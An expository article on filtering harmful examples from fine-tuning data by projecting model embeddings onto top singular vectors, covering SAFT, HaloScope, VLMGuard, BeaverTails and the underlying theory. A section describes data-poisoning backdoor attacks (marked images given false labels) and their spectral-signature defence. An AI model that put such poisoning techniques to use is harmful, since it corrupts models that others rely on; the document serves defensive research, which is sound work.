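# Filtering harmful training examples with subspace projection scores from model embeddings

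## Mixed training data, embeddings and singular vectors

Supervised fine-tuning adapts a language model to a task by training it further on example prompts, each paired with the response the model should learn to give. Developers gather these pairs from chat logs, forums, paid writers and other models, and some contain material the developers don't want, such as hate speech or instructions for theft. Subspace projection filtering finds this material without anyone having to read every example. The filter runs each example through a language model, records the vector the model computes for it, finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most, and discards the examples whose vectors lie far out along those directions. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) applied this idea to fine-tuning data under the name SAFT. Even a small share of harmful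 examples can make the fine-tuned model more harmful. Some data that looks harmless can do the same, and *DataShield* (2026) describes a related filter for such data.

### The mixture model

The filter starts from N pairs of prompt and response. Each pair is harmful or benign, and nobody has recorded which. Choi and colleagues treat the pairs as independent random draws from one distribution with two parts:

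P = π P_harmful + (1 − π) P_benign

Here P_harmful is the distribution of harmful pairs, P_benign is the distribution of benign pairs, and π is the contamination ratio, the share of harmful examples. Each example is drawn independently, from P_harmful with probability π and from P_benign otherwise. With π = 0.1, a dataset of 3,000 examples holds about 300 harmful ones. Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model, after Peter Huber's 1964 work on estimating averages from data with outliers. Du, Xiao and Li (2024) applied it in *HaloScope* to false statements among a model's answers, and Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it in *VLMGuard* to malicious prompts for models that take both images and text.

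The model assumes that every example belongs wholly to one class, with no degrees of harm, and that the draws are independent. It assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution. Real datasets can violate both assumptions, since some examples are borderline and others are related, such as several answers to the same question or a thousand near-copies from one malicious contributor. The formula allows any π between 0 and 1, but Fang and colleagues explicitly assume that harmful examples are rare, and their argument for the score depends on this.

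### Other ways to clean a dataset

People can find harmful examples by reading them, and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how much work this takes. The researchers' contractor screened about 200 candidates to find 70 annotators, who worked full time for roughly $7 to $9 an hour. The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks. They and the annotators disagreed about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, and about topics such as gun control. Agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months, and splitting the judgement into narrower yes-or-no questions helped a good deal. A fine-tuning set can also be far larger than such a team could handle quickly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) filters Tulu 3, a popular public set of 939,343 examples. One person spending a minute on each example would need almost eight working years.

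Moderation models are classifiers already trained to flag harmful text. They take little compute to run, but they apply their makers' definition of harm. Ji and colleagues asked four language models 140 provocative questions, ten for each of 14 kinds of harm, and ran the results through two public moderation services. Google's Perspective API reacted to keywords and flagged sexual vocabulary even in appropriate answers. OpenAI's moderation service found no harm in the two weakest models' answers in several categories, including terrorism and privacy, although human annotators, GPT-4 and the researchers' own classifier agreed that at least half of those answers were harmful. These were the 2023 versions, and ten questions per category is a coarse test. The mismatch between a service's list of harms and a developer's own list is a more lasting problem than the error rates.

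A third option is to ask a language model whether each dialogue is harmful to use for fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues put this to Llama-2 and Vicuna as a yes-or-no question. Llama-2 was worse at picking out harmful examples than random removal, and Vicuna removed so much of the dataset that fine-tuning on the rest was pointless. Both are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so I would not assume the results hold for current models.

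Ji and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 matched human judgments more closely than the classifier they had trained for the task, and *Follow the Gradient* treats a language-model judge as the standard content filter. A new projection filter should therefore use such a judge as the baseline to beat.

The projection score is attractive because it is calculated without labels. Labels are needed only to choose the settings, for which Choi and colleagues used 100 labelled examples. Fang and colleagues add that labelled collections go out of date as attackers change their methods and new models produce new kinds of text. The drawback of calculating the score without labels is that no step defines harm.

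### BeaverTails

The main SAFT experiments use BeaverTails, the dataset produced by the annotation effort described above. It consists of questions, answers, and a safe or unsafe label for each question-answer pair. Most of the questions come from red-teaming dialogues, in which people try to provoke an AI assistant into a harmful reply. Alpaca-7B, a small model with weak safety behaviour, generated several answers to each question at a high randomness setting so that the answers would differ.

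Ji and colleagues released two versions. The smaller has 30,207 pairs on 7,774 questions. One annotator judged each pair, and 57% of the pairs are unsafe. The larger has 99,734 distinct pairs on 16,851 questions. An average of 3.34 annotators judged each pair, and 55% of the labels are unsafe. Papers often give the larger version's size as 333,963 pairs, but that figure counts annotations. *SAFETY-J* (2024) reports 3,021 pairs in the test set, of which 1,733 are unsafe.

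Annotators label each question-answer pair as a whole and mark it safe only if it carries no risk in any of the 14 harm categories. For example, one red-team question asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The pair is unsafe if the answer is about distracting the employees, and safe if the answer is that theft is illegal and has serious consequences. The same question can therefore appear under both labels, and often does. *Representation Noising* (2024) drew 18,106 samples from BeaverTails in which an unsafe question had both an unsafe answer and a safe one. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes most conflicts between its verdicts and the BeaverTails labels to this labeling rule and to differences in how the two define harm.

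Annotators agreed on the dataset's safety labels only 81.68% of the time, so a filter that matched the labels perfectly would be matching a good deal of noise. The benign class consists largely of acceptable answers to provocative questions, whereas the benign part of an ordinary fine-tuning set is recipes, code and homework help. Separating harmful examples from these answers is a different problem from separating them from ordinary benign data, and probably a harder one.

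### Embeddings, layers and tokens

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes the steps that follow. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of L blocks, or layers. In each block, self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately.

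Each layer produces one vector of d numbers for each token. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so a 100-token example yields 3,200 vectors, and the designer of a filter has to pick one or combine several. "Embedding" here means the vector at the chosen layer and token. Many papers use the word only for the vectors in the initial lookup table, which carry no context and are of little use for filtering.

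In these models, a mask on self-attention blocks each token from receiving information from later tokens, so the vector at token t depends only on tokens 1 to t (*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, 2026). In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) regard this as a defect and work around it by feeding the model the text twice, so that vectors from the second copy can reflect all of the first.

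Under a causal attention mask, an embedding can reflect only the tokens up to its position. Du and colleagues use the vector at the last token of an example, which can reflect both prompt and response. SAFT takes its embedding at the start of the response, where the model has processed the prompt and almost none of the answer. On BeaverTails, two pairs with the same question and different answers therefore get nearly the same embedding, even when one pair is safe and the other is not, and no score computed from that embedding can distinguish them.

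### Centring, singular vectors and projection

With one embedding per example, the dataset is a set of N points in d-dimensional space. Centring subtracts the average embedding from every point, which moves their mean to the origin. Projecting a point onto a line through the origin means dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line and measuring how far along the line it lands. Singular value decomposition finds the line on which the projections are most spread out, then repeats the search among lines perpendicular to those already found.

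In symbols, let z_i be the embedding of example i, and let ⟨z, v⟩ be the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Then:

- Centring: μ = (1/N) Σ_i z_i, and z_i − μ replaces z_i.
- First singular vector: v_1 is the vector v of length 1 that maximises Σ_i ⟨z_i, v⟩².
- Singular values: d_j² = Σ_i ⟨z_i, v_j⟩².
- All at once: Z = U D Vᵀ, where the rows of Z are the centred embeddings, the columns of V are v_1, v_2, ..., and D has the singular values on its diagonal in decreasing order. U holds each example's coordinates along these directions, divided by the singular values.

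The first k singular vectors span a k-dimensional subspace, and the projection of z_i onto it has squared length ⟨z_i, v_1⟩² + ... + ⟨z_i, v_k⟩².

Hsu (2022), in *Singular value decomposition*, shows that this subspace is also the one closest to the points. By Pythagoras' theorem, a point's squared distance from the origin equals the squared length of its projection plus its squared distance from the subspace. The total is fixed, so making the projections as long as possible makes the leftover distances as short as possible. Hsu's example has four points, already centred, with v_1 = (½, ½, ½, ½) and v_2 = (½, −½, ½, −½):

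| Point | Along v_1 | Along v_2 | Squared length | Squared distance left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 0) | 3 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| (−1, −3, 0, −2) | −3 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 1, 3) | 3 | −2 | 14 | 1 |
| (−2, 0, −3, −1) | −3 | −2 | 14 | 1 |

The squares in the v_1 column add up to 36 and those in the v_2 column to 16, so the singular values are 6 and 4. These two of the four directions account for 52 of the total squared length of 56.

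The same calculation has an older name in statistics, principal component analysis. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis* that it is a singular value decomposition of the centred data. The covariance matrix, S = ZᵀZ/(N − 1), is a d-by-d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix scales without turning, are the right singular vectors, and the variance along v_j is d_j²/(N − 1). In Hsu's example, the variances are 36/3 = 12 and 16/3, or about 5.3. "First principal direction", "top eigenvector of the covariance" and "first right singular vector" all refer to v_1.

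Jolliffe and Cadima also note that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Different software may return v_1 or −v_1, so a positive coordinate has no meaning by itself. They also note that the directions depend on scale. Coordinates with large values have more influence on v_1, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first gives different singular vectors. SAFT centres the embeddings but does not rescale them.

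The vector v_1 is the direction of greatest variation in the dataset, whatever the cause, and nothing in these formulas measures harm. If a dataset is half English and half Chinese, v_1 might well separate the languages.

### Measuring a filter

Precision is the share of removed examples that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful examples that the filter removes. In one SAFT experiment where 900 of 3,000 examples were harmful (π = 0.3), Choi and colleagues report a precision of 53.97% and a recall of 58.89%. These percentages mean that the filter removed 982 examples, of which 530 were harmful. The other 370 harmful examples made up 18% of the remaining data. Some papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 56.32% here.

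Both measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter removes an example, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two harmful examples score 9 and 4 and three benign ones score 5, 2 and 1, the harmful example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the SAFT experiment above, the AUROC was 0.6868.

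AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful examples are. The SAFT filter above removed 452 of 2,100 benign examples, or about 22%. If it removed harmful and benign examples at the same rates in a dataset with π = 0.1, its AUROC would not change, but its precision would fall from 54% to about 23%.

The harmfulness score is the percentage of the fine-tuned model's answers to test questions that a moderation model judges harmful, so 290 harmful answers out of 1,000 give a score of 29. Choi and colleagues take their moderation model from the BeaverTails project, so it shares the same conception of harm as the training data's labels, including its mistakes.

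To check that the model is still useful after filtering, they also compare its answers to benign test questions with the reference answers in BeaverTails. They measure text similarity with BLEURT, a trained model, and ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping sequences of words. Alpaca-7B wrote the reference answers, so a high helpfulness score means that the model's answers are similar to Alpaca's.

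## How the score is computed

A projection filter reduces each example to a single number, the projection score, and removes the examples whose score is above a threshold. The procedure Choi and colleagues use has nine steps:

1. Run each of the N examples through the language model and record its embedding at one chosen layer and token.
2. Average the embeddings to get μ, and subtract μ from each. From here on, z_i is the centred embedding of example i.
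3. Stack the centred embeddings as the rows of a matrix Z, compute its singular value decomposition, and keep the first k right singular vectors v_1, ..., v_k.
4. Project each example onto each of these vectors, which gives k coordinates ⟨z_i, v_j⟩.
5. Square the coordinates.
6. Average the k squares to get the score s_i.
7. Compare s_i with the threshold τ.
8. Remove every example with s_i > τ.
9. Fine-tune the model on the remaining examples in the ordinary way.

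The developer also has to choose the layer, the token, k and τ, usually with a small labelled set.

With one direction the score is

s_i = ⟨z_i, v_1⟩²

and with k directions it is

s_i = (1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} ⟨z_i, v_j⟩²

Dividing by k doesn't change the order of the examples, nor does it make scores for different k interchangeable. The average score over the dataset is (d_1² + ... + d_k²)/(kN), which falls as k grows because each new direction has a smaller singular value than the last. A developer who changes k therefore has to choose τ again.

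The same formula can score an example from outside the dataset, using the stored μ and singular vectors. The labelled examples for choosing τ should be scored this way, because a new mean and new singular vectors computed from 100 examples would put their scores on a different scale. For false statements, Du and colleagues found that stored vectors can also work on another dataset. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.763 on the question set TruthfulQA with vectors from a different question set, TriviaQA, compared with 0.786 with vectors from TruthfulQA.

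### The top singular vector and the squares

The vector v_1 gives the largest possible sum of squared projections, and a short calculation shows why. Any vector v of length 1 is a combination c_1 v_1 + ... + c_d v_d, where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Putting this into the sum gives

Σ_i ⟨z_i, v⟩² = c_1² d_1² + c_2² d_2² + ... + c_d² d_d²

The cross terms are zero because the examples' coordinates along different singular vectors are uncorrelated. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, d_1². It equals d_1² when c_1 is 1 or −1 and the other coefficients are 0, so the best v is v_1 or −v_1.

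Because the sum uses squares, one example 10 units from the mean contributes as much as 100 examples at 1 unit. A small group of harmful examples can therefore determine v_1 if it lies far enough from the mean.

Squaring also removes the sign of the coordinate, which has to be removed at some step because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Examples far from the mean on either side therefore score high. The filter can remove harmful examples on both sides, but if they all lie on one side, it will also remove any benign examples equally far from the mean on the other. A harmful example close to the mean scores near zero, wherever the other harmful examples lie.

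For k = 1, the absolute value of the coordinate would rank the examples in the same order as its square. For larger k, squares have an advantage because their sum is the squared length of the example's projection onto the subspace, which does not depend on the choice of perpendicular axes within it. When d_1 and d_2 are almost equal, a few added examples can rotate v_1 and v_2 a long way within their shared plane. This rotation would change scores with k = 1 a great deal but barely affect scores with k = 2.

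### A ten-point example

Suppose a dataset has ten examples with two-dimensional embeddings. Eight are benign, with two at each of (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The other two are harmful and lie at (5, 1) and (5, −1), so the harmful fraction π is 0.2. The mean of all ten embeddings is (1, 0).

| Original points | Number | Centred | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Weighted score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
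| Benign (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 4 | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Benign (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign (−1, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Harmful (5, 1) and (5, −1) | 2 | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | 16 | 8.5 | 54.3 |

The squared horizontal coordinates of the centred points add up to 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 44, and the squared vertical coordinates add up to 6. The products of the two coordinates sum to zero, so the singular vectors lie along the axes. On a line tilted by an angle θ from the horizontal, the sum of squared projections is 44 cos²θ + 6 sin²θ. This sum is 44 on the horizontal axis, 25 at 45 degrees and 6 on the vertical axis. Therefore v_1 lies along the horizontal axis, with d_1 = √44 ≈ 6.6, and v_2 lies along the vertical axis, with d_2 = √6 ≈ 2.4.

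With k = 1, benign points score 0, 1 or 4 and both harmful points score 16. Any threshold τ with 4 ≤ τ < 16 removes only the two harmful points, and the AUROC is 1. The harmful points make up a fifth of the data and account for 32 of the 44 units along v_1.

The benign points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally far from the benign average, but one pair scores 0 and the other 4 because the harmful points shift the overall mean one unit towards them. If a developer had a trusted benign sample and subtracted the benign average, (0, 0), instead, v_1 would still be horizontal, the harmful points would score 25, and no benign point would score more than 1.

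With k = 2, the subspace is the whole plane, and the score is half the squared distance from the mean. In real embeddings, k is far smaller than d, and most of an example's distance from the mean lies outside the subspace, so it doesn't affect the score.

The developer could run the filter again on the eight benign points that remain. These points have a mean of (0, 0), and their squared coordinates add up to 4 along each axis. No direction is better than any other, so the software returns an arbitrary one and some benign points get the highest scores. The score only ranks examples within a dataset, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the dataset contains anything harmful. A developer who always removes the top 10% will do so even when every example is benign.

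### Weighting the directions

The last column of the table uses a variant from Du and colleagues' HaloScope and Fang and colleagues' VLMGuard. It multiplies each squared coordinate by the singular value of its direction:

s_i = (1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} d_j ⟨z_i, v_j⟩²

With k = 1, the weight multiplies every score by d_1, which doesn't change the ranking. With more directions, the weights add to the influence of the leading ones, which already count for more because the coordinates along them tend to be larger. In the ten-point example with k = 2, the horizontal direction supplies 88% of the total score without weights and 95% with them.

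Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a data point is, divides each squared coordinate by the variance along its direction. A point then stands out if it is far from the mean relative to the spread along any direction, even one with little variance. Both versions of the projection score instead depend on harm lying along the directions with the most variance.

Fang and colleagues weight each direction by its singular value, although they call their score "variance-weighted". Variance grows with the square of the singular value, so weighting by variance would favour the leading directions much more. In the ten-point example, the first direction has 2.7 times the weight of the second, but would have 7.3 times the weight if variances were used.

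The weights also make the score depend on the size of the dataset. Each d_j² is a sum over examples, so duplicating every example leaves the unweighted scores unchanged but multiplies the weighted ones by √2. A threshold chosen on a small sample would be too low for the full dataset, and the filter would remove too many examples. Dividing each d_j by √N fixes this.

The evidence for weighting is consistent but fairly weak. Du and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted scores on two language models and two question sets, and the weighted score gave a higher AUROC in all four cases, by 0.008 to 0.038. Fang and colleagues found gains of 0.022 to 0.039 on three mixtures of malicious and benign prompts. On one of these mixtures, the gain of 0.032 equalled the standard deviation of the weighted method's AUROC over five runs. All seven comparisons measure a classifier trained after scoring,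 so they show the effect of the weights only indirectly, and none involves fine-tuning data. Choi and colleagues report results only for the unweighted score. This score is simpler, so it is a reasonable default unless a labelled sample shows that weights help.

### From poisoned images to fine-tuning data

The score for k = 1 was used on image classifiers before it was used on language models. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used it to counter tampering with training data. The attacker adds images that carry a false label and a small mark, such as one coloured pixel. The trained classifier then works normally on ordinary images but assigns the false label to any image with the mark. Tran and colleagues trained a classifier on the contaminated data, took embeddings from one of its later layers, and computed a separate mean and top singular vector for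 each label. They scored each image by its squared projection onto the vector for its label, removed the highest scorers, and trained a new classifier from scratch. In one test, the attacker had added 500 marked ships labelled as frogs, and the first classifier labelled 93.7% of marked test ships as frogs. The filter removed 497 of the 500, and the new classifier made this error on only 0.1% of marked test ships.

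They borrowed the idea from robust statistics, the study of how to estimate averages and variances when part of the data is corrupt. They removed a fixed number of the top-scoring images from each label instead of setting a threshold score. This number was 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images they thought possible, to allow for some clean images among the top scores. With 500 poisoned images, they removed 750 images per label, including from the nine labels that the attacker had not poisoned. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images still stayed at about 92–93%.

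The method needed good embeddings. The same calculation failed to find the poisoned images when it was run on raw pixels. Neither the length of an embedding nor its projection onto a random direction separated poisoned images from clean ones well.

Two features of this setting made the problem easier than it is for fine-tuning data. First, the classifier had already trained on the poisoned images, and because the mark predicts the label, training had made the mark more prominent in the embeddings. SAFT computes its embeddings before the model has trained on the dataset, so it can only detect harm through features the model already has. Second, scoring each label separately removed the differences between classes, such as frogs and trucks, from the variance. A fine-tuning set usually has no such labels, so differences in topic still contribute to the variance.

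*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied the score, previously used on poisoned images, to images of unfamiliar kinds. It replaced embeddings with gradients, which record how each example would change the classifier's weights, and subtracted the average gradient of a labelled clean set. This subtraction corresponds to centring the ten points on (0, 0). Later in 2024, HaloScope applied the score to language models and false statements. It used embeddings again and subtracted the mean of the unlabelled mixture, so it needed no clean set. It also added more directions and the singular-value weights.

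SAFT applied the score to fine-tuning data and dropped the weights. With k = 1, its formula is the same as the one in the 2018 paper, which Choi and colleagues do not cite. They suggest that the score could rank responses for preference-based training methods. With SAFT's embedding, this would not work for two responses to the same prompt, because their scores would be nearly equal.

VLMGuard applied HaloScope's weighted formula to prompts that combine an image with text. Xuefeng Du, Reshmi Ghosh and colleagues posted the first version in 2024, and Fang and colleagues kept the formula in the 2026 revision. The revision adds a mathematical analysis of the score, but without the weights.

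SAFT cleans a single dataset, so it deletes the high-scoring examples directly. HaloScope and VLMGuard have to classify new text after deployment, so they use the thresholded scores as pseudo-labels to train a small neural network. Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, who also publish as Sean Du and Sharon Li, co-wrote all four papers from 2024 onwards, so good results in these papers are not four independent confirmations of the method.

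### Computing cost

Scoring takes one forward pass per example, which runs the example through the model without changing its weights, and one decomposition of the embeddings for the whole dataset. The forward passes account for nearly all of the computation. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, or 700 billion for a 100-token example. Decomposing 3,000 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each takes about as much computation as running a single example through the model.

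The computation stays relatively small even for large datasets. For the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, building the covariance matrix takes about 16 trillion multiplications, roughly as many as two dozen forward passes. The embeddings fill about 15 gigabytes at four bytes per number, but a program can add up the covariance matrix in batches, so they need not all be in memory at once. The matrix takes only 67 megabytes.

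Fine-tuning takes far more compute than scoring. Each training step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes one to two times as much compute as the forward pass. Choi and colleagues train for four epochs, or passes through the data, which takes as much compute as 8 to 12 forward passes per example. If the same model does the scoring, the filter adds roughly a tenth to the compute needed for fine-tuning, and removing examples offsets some of that increase.

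Two shortcuts reduce the compute needed for scoring. If the embedding comes from a middle layer, the program can skip the layers above it. If it comes from the end of the prompt or the start of the response, the program can skip all later tokens. *DataShield* takes the second shortcut, using the prompt's last token as a substitute for the response, on the grounds that full forward passes over a large dataset take too much compute. That concern is reasonable for a developer who wants to pick a few thousand examples from a pool of millions, but weaker for one who is about to fine-tune on nearly the whole dataset anyway.

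## When the top singular vector points towards harm

The vector v_1 is the direction of greatest variance, so harmful examples can affect it only through the variance they add. If enough of them lie far enough from the benign examples, v_1 points roughly from the benign average towards the harmful average, and the projection score separates the harmful examples from the benign ones. Otherwise v_1 reflects some other difference, such as topic or length. Comparing the variance caused by the difference between the classes with the variance caused by everything else shows which case applies.

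### Splitting the variance

Let μ_b and μ_h be the average benign and harmful embeddings. Their difference is δ = μ_h − μ_b, its length is the mean gap Δ, and u = δ/Δ is the direction from the benign average to the harmful one. The overall mean μ lies on the line between the two averages. When harmful examples are rare, it lies close to the benign one:

μ_b − μ = −πδ and μ_h − μ = (1 − π)δ

An example's offset from the overall mean is the sum of its offset from its class average and the class average's offset from the overall mean. The variance along a direction v is the average square of this sum, projected onto v. The cross term averages to zero, because within each class the examples' offsets from their own average cancel out. The squared offsets of the class averages contribute

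(1 − π)π²⟨v, δ⟩² + π(1 − π)²⟨v, δ⟩² = π(1 − π)⟨v, δ⟩²

Collecting all directions into one covariance matrix gives the decomposition that both Tran and colleagues and Fang and colleagues use:

S = S_within + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, where S_within = (1 − π)S_b + πS_h

S_b and S_h are the covariance matrices of the benign and harmful embeddings. The last term adds variance π(1 − π)Δ² along u and none perpendicular to u.

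In the ten-point example from the previous section, π is 0.2 and δ is (5, 0), so the class difference adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 to the horizontal variance. The variance within the classes is 0.4 horizontally and 0.6 vertically, so the totals are 4.4 and 0.6. These equal the earlier sums of squares, 44 and 6, divided by ten. The class difference makes up nearly all of the horizontal variance, and without it v_1 would have been vertical.

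The vector v_1 is the direction in which the total is largest. If the within-class variance were the same in every direction, even a tiny difference between the classes would make v_1 equal u exactly. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) credits Vempala and Wang with the general result that, for bell-shaped clusters that spread equally in all directions, the top principal components span a subspace containing the cluster averages.

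Language-model embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components held 40–90% of the variance in six models with vectors of about 5,000 numbers. Even at 40%, each of those 30 has on average about 110 times the variance of each remaining component. The measurement pools tokens from all layers, which probably adds to the concentration. *PluriHarms* (2026) used one embedding per prompt, for prompts on which people's judgments of harm vary, and found that 42 components held 64% of the variance and 119 held 95%. A small set of prompts can also exaggerate the concentration, since N points span at most N − 1 directions. Still, for the top singular vector to point towards harm, the variance due to the harmful group usually has to exceed the large variance that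 ordinary text already has along a few directions.

### How far apart the classes must be

Write ‖S_within‖ for the within-class variance along the direction where it is largest. Fang and colleagues prove that v_1 lies within 45 degrees of u, ignoring its arbitrary sign, whenever

π(1 − π)Δ² ≥ 2‖S_within‖

The proof compares two directions. Along u, the total variance is at least π(1 − π)Δ². Along v_1 it must be at least as large, because v_1 has the greatest variance of all. But the variance along v_1 consists of at most ‖S_within‖ from within the classes, plus π(1 − π)Δ²⟨v_1, u⟩² from the class difference. Rearranging gives

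⟨v_1, u⟩² ≥ 1 − ‖S_within‖ / (π(1 − π)Δ²)

Under the condition, the right-hand side is at least 1/2, and a squared cosine of 1/2 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

If distances are scaled so that ‖S_within‖ = 1, then at π = 0.1, Δ² must be at least 2/0.09 = 22.2, so Δ must be at least about 4.7. At π = 0.005, Δ must be at least about 20. When π is small, the required gap is proportional to 1/√π, so a harmful group a quarter of the size has to be twice as far away.

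A classifier trained on labels can work with much smaller gaps. Suppose both classes are bell-shaped along δ with a standard deviation of 1, and Δ = 2. Ranking the examples by their coordinate along δ then gives an AUROC of 0.92. At π = 0.1, however, the class difference adds only 0.36 to the variance along δ, for a total of 1.36. If topic or language produces a variance of 1.4 along a perpendicular direction, the top singular vector can align with that direction instead, and a filter with k = 1 can miss a difference that a classifier trained on labels would find easily.

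Alignment concerns the direction only. A filter also needs a threshold that separates the examples once it has projected them, and Tran and colleagues define a property that covers both. For π below 1/2, they call two classes spectrally separable if some distance t satisfies two conditions:

- Fewer than a share π of the benign examples lie farther than t from the overall mean along v_1.
- Fewer than a share π of the harmful examples lie closer than t.

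Removing every example beyond t then catches more than a fraction 1 − π of the harmful examples, and more than half of the examples it removes are harmful. With 3,000 examples and π = 0.1, the filter would remove more than 270 of the 300 harmful examples and fewer than 270 of the 2,700 benign ones. In the worst case, the filter is useful but imprecise, because nearly half of the examples it removes could be benign.

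Their sufficient condition is

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/π

where σ² bounds the variance of either class in any direction. The argument goes as follows:

1. The comparison of u and v_1 above, with σ² in place of ‖S_within‖, gives ⟨v_1, δ⟩² ≥ Δ² − σ²/(π(1 − π)). Under the condition this is at least two thirds of Δ², and therefore at least 4σ²/π. Along v_1, the class averages are at least 2σ/√π apart.
2. Chebyshev's inequality limits how many examples can stray far from their average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Along v_1, fewer than a share π of either class lies more than σ/√π from its own class average.
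3. The benign average lies close to the overall mean and the harmful average lies far from it, so a distance t between the two groups has few examples on the wrong side.

In step 3, the published proof omits a factor of 1 − 2π. Along v_1, the two class averages' distances from the overall mean differ by 1 − 2π times the distance between the averages. With this factor included, the constant 6 is still large enough for π up to about 0.05, but at π = 0.1 the same argument requires a constant of about 7.4. The correction is small when contamination is rare but becomes large as π approaches 1/2.

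With σ² = 1, the published condition requires a Δ of 7.7 at π = 0.1 and 35 at π = 0.005. Tran and colleagues also give a version for finite datasets, which replaces the 6 with 10 and requires on the order of d log N/π examples. For 4,096-dimensional embeddings and π = 0.1, that is roughly half a million examples, up to an unspecified constant, whereas the SAFT experiment described earlier had 3,000. The theory explains what the filter depends on, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter works on a dataset as small as SAFT's.

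### The gap between the average scores

Fang and colleagues take a different approach and bound the difference between the two classes' average scores. Their bound covers any number of directions. It uses the capture α_k, the share of δ's squared length that lies in the subspace:

α_k = ⟨v_1, u⟩² + ... + ⟨v_k, u⟩²

A capture of 1 means that δ lies entirely in the subspace, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to it. For the sum of the k squared coordinates, which is k times the projection score, the harmful average exceeds the benign average by at least

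(1 − 2π)α_kΔ² − 2kσ²

The first term comes from the shift between the class averages. Inside the subspace, the harmful average has a squared distance of (1 − π)²α_kΔ² from the overall mean, and the benign average has π²α_kΔ². Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − 2π)α_kΔ². The second term allows for the spread within each class, which adds between 0 and kσ² to that class's average score. The spread can therefore lower the difference in average scores by at most kσ², so the bound would hold with k in place of 2k.

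The ten-point example with k = 1 has α_1 = 1, so the mean-shift term is 0.6 × 25 = 15. The harmful points score 16 and the benign points average 1.5, a difference of 14.5. This is 0.5 less than the mean-shift term because the benign points have a horizontal variance of 0.5.

When half the dataset is harmful, 1 − 2π is zero and the mean-shift term vanishes, because the overall mean lies halfway between the class averages. Above one half, the term is negative and tends to give the benign minority higher scores. The table shows this alongside the gap needed for alignment, again with ‖S_within‖ = 1.

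| π | Variance added along u, as a share of Δ² | Δ needed for alignment | Mean-shift factor, 1 − 2π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 20.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 14.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 6.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 4.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.210 | 3.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 0.245 | 2.9 | −0.14 |

As the share of harmful examples, π, rises towards 0.5, v_1 aligns more easily with the direction that separates harmful from safe examples, but the squared score becomes worse at telling them apart. At π = 0.5, where alignment is easiest, the two classes may lie on opposite sides of the mean with no overlap, but squaring the projection removes the sign that distinguishes them. The last row uses the unsafe share of the smaller BeaverTails release, so running the filter on that whole release would tend to remove safe answers.

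This problem is easy to miss in the main text of the VLMGuard paper, which gives the difference informally as about (1 − π)Δ² minus a constant. The first term is still half of Δ² when π = 0.5, but the full theorem in the appendix contains the factor 1 − 2π, which is then zero. Fang and colleagues report that their complete detector remains stable when 90% of the prompts are malicious. The mean-shift term is strongly negative at that proportion, so it cannot explain the stability. Possible explanations are the detector's second stage, a trained classifier, and greater variation among malicious prompts than among benign ones.

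A positive bound does not guarantee that a given harmful example scores higher than benign data, because a few extreme examples can raise the harmful average while most of the class scores no higher. The allowance for spread also grows with k, while α_k cannot exceed 1, so adding directions improves the bound only if they capture enough of δ to offset the extra variance.

### The assumptions in plain words

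The projection score works as a harm filter under three assumptions:

- **Harm is rare, but not too rare.** The harmful share has to be well below one half for harmful examples to lie farther from the mean than benign ones. It also has to be large enough for the class difference to add noticeable variance.
- **Harmful examples share a direction.** They have to differ from benign examples in roughly the same way, or their shifts partly cancel when averaged.
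- **The shift is larger than the variation in benign data.** What matters is the benign variation along the directions that compete with δ, even if that variation has nothing to do with harm.

The 14 harm categories in BeaverTails show why the second assumption matters. Suppose that each category had the same number of examples and lay at the same distance L from the benign average, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. The average of all harmful examples would then be only L/√14, or 0.27 L, from the benign average. The examples in each category would have to create a direction on their own, and at π = 0.1 they would make up only 0.7% of the dataset.

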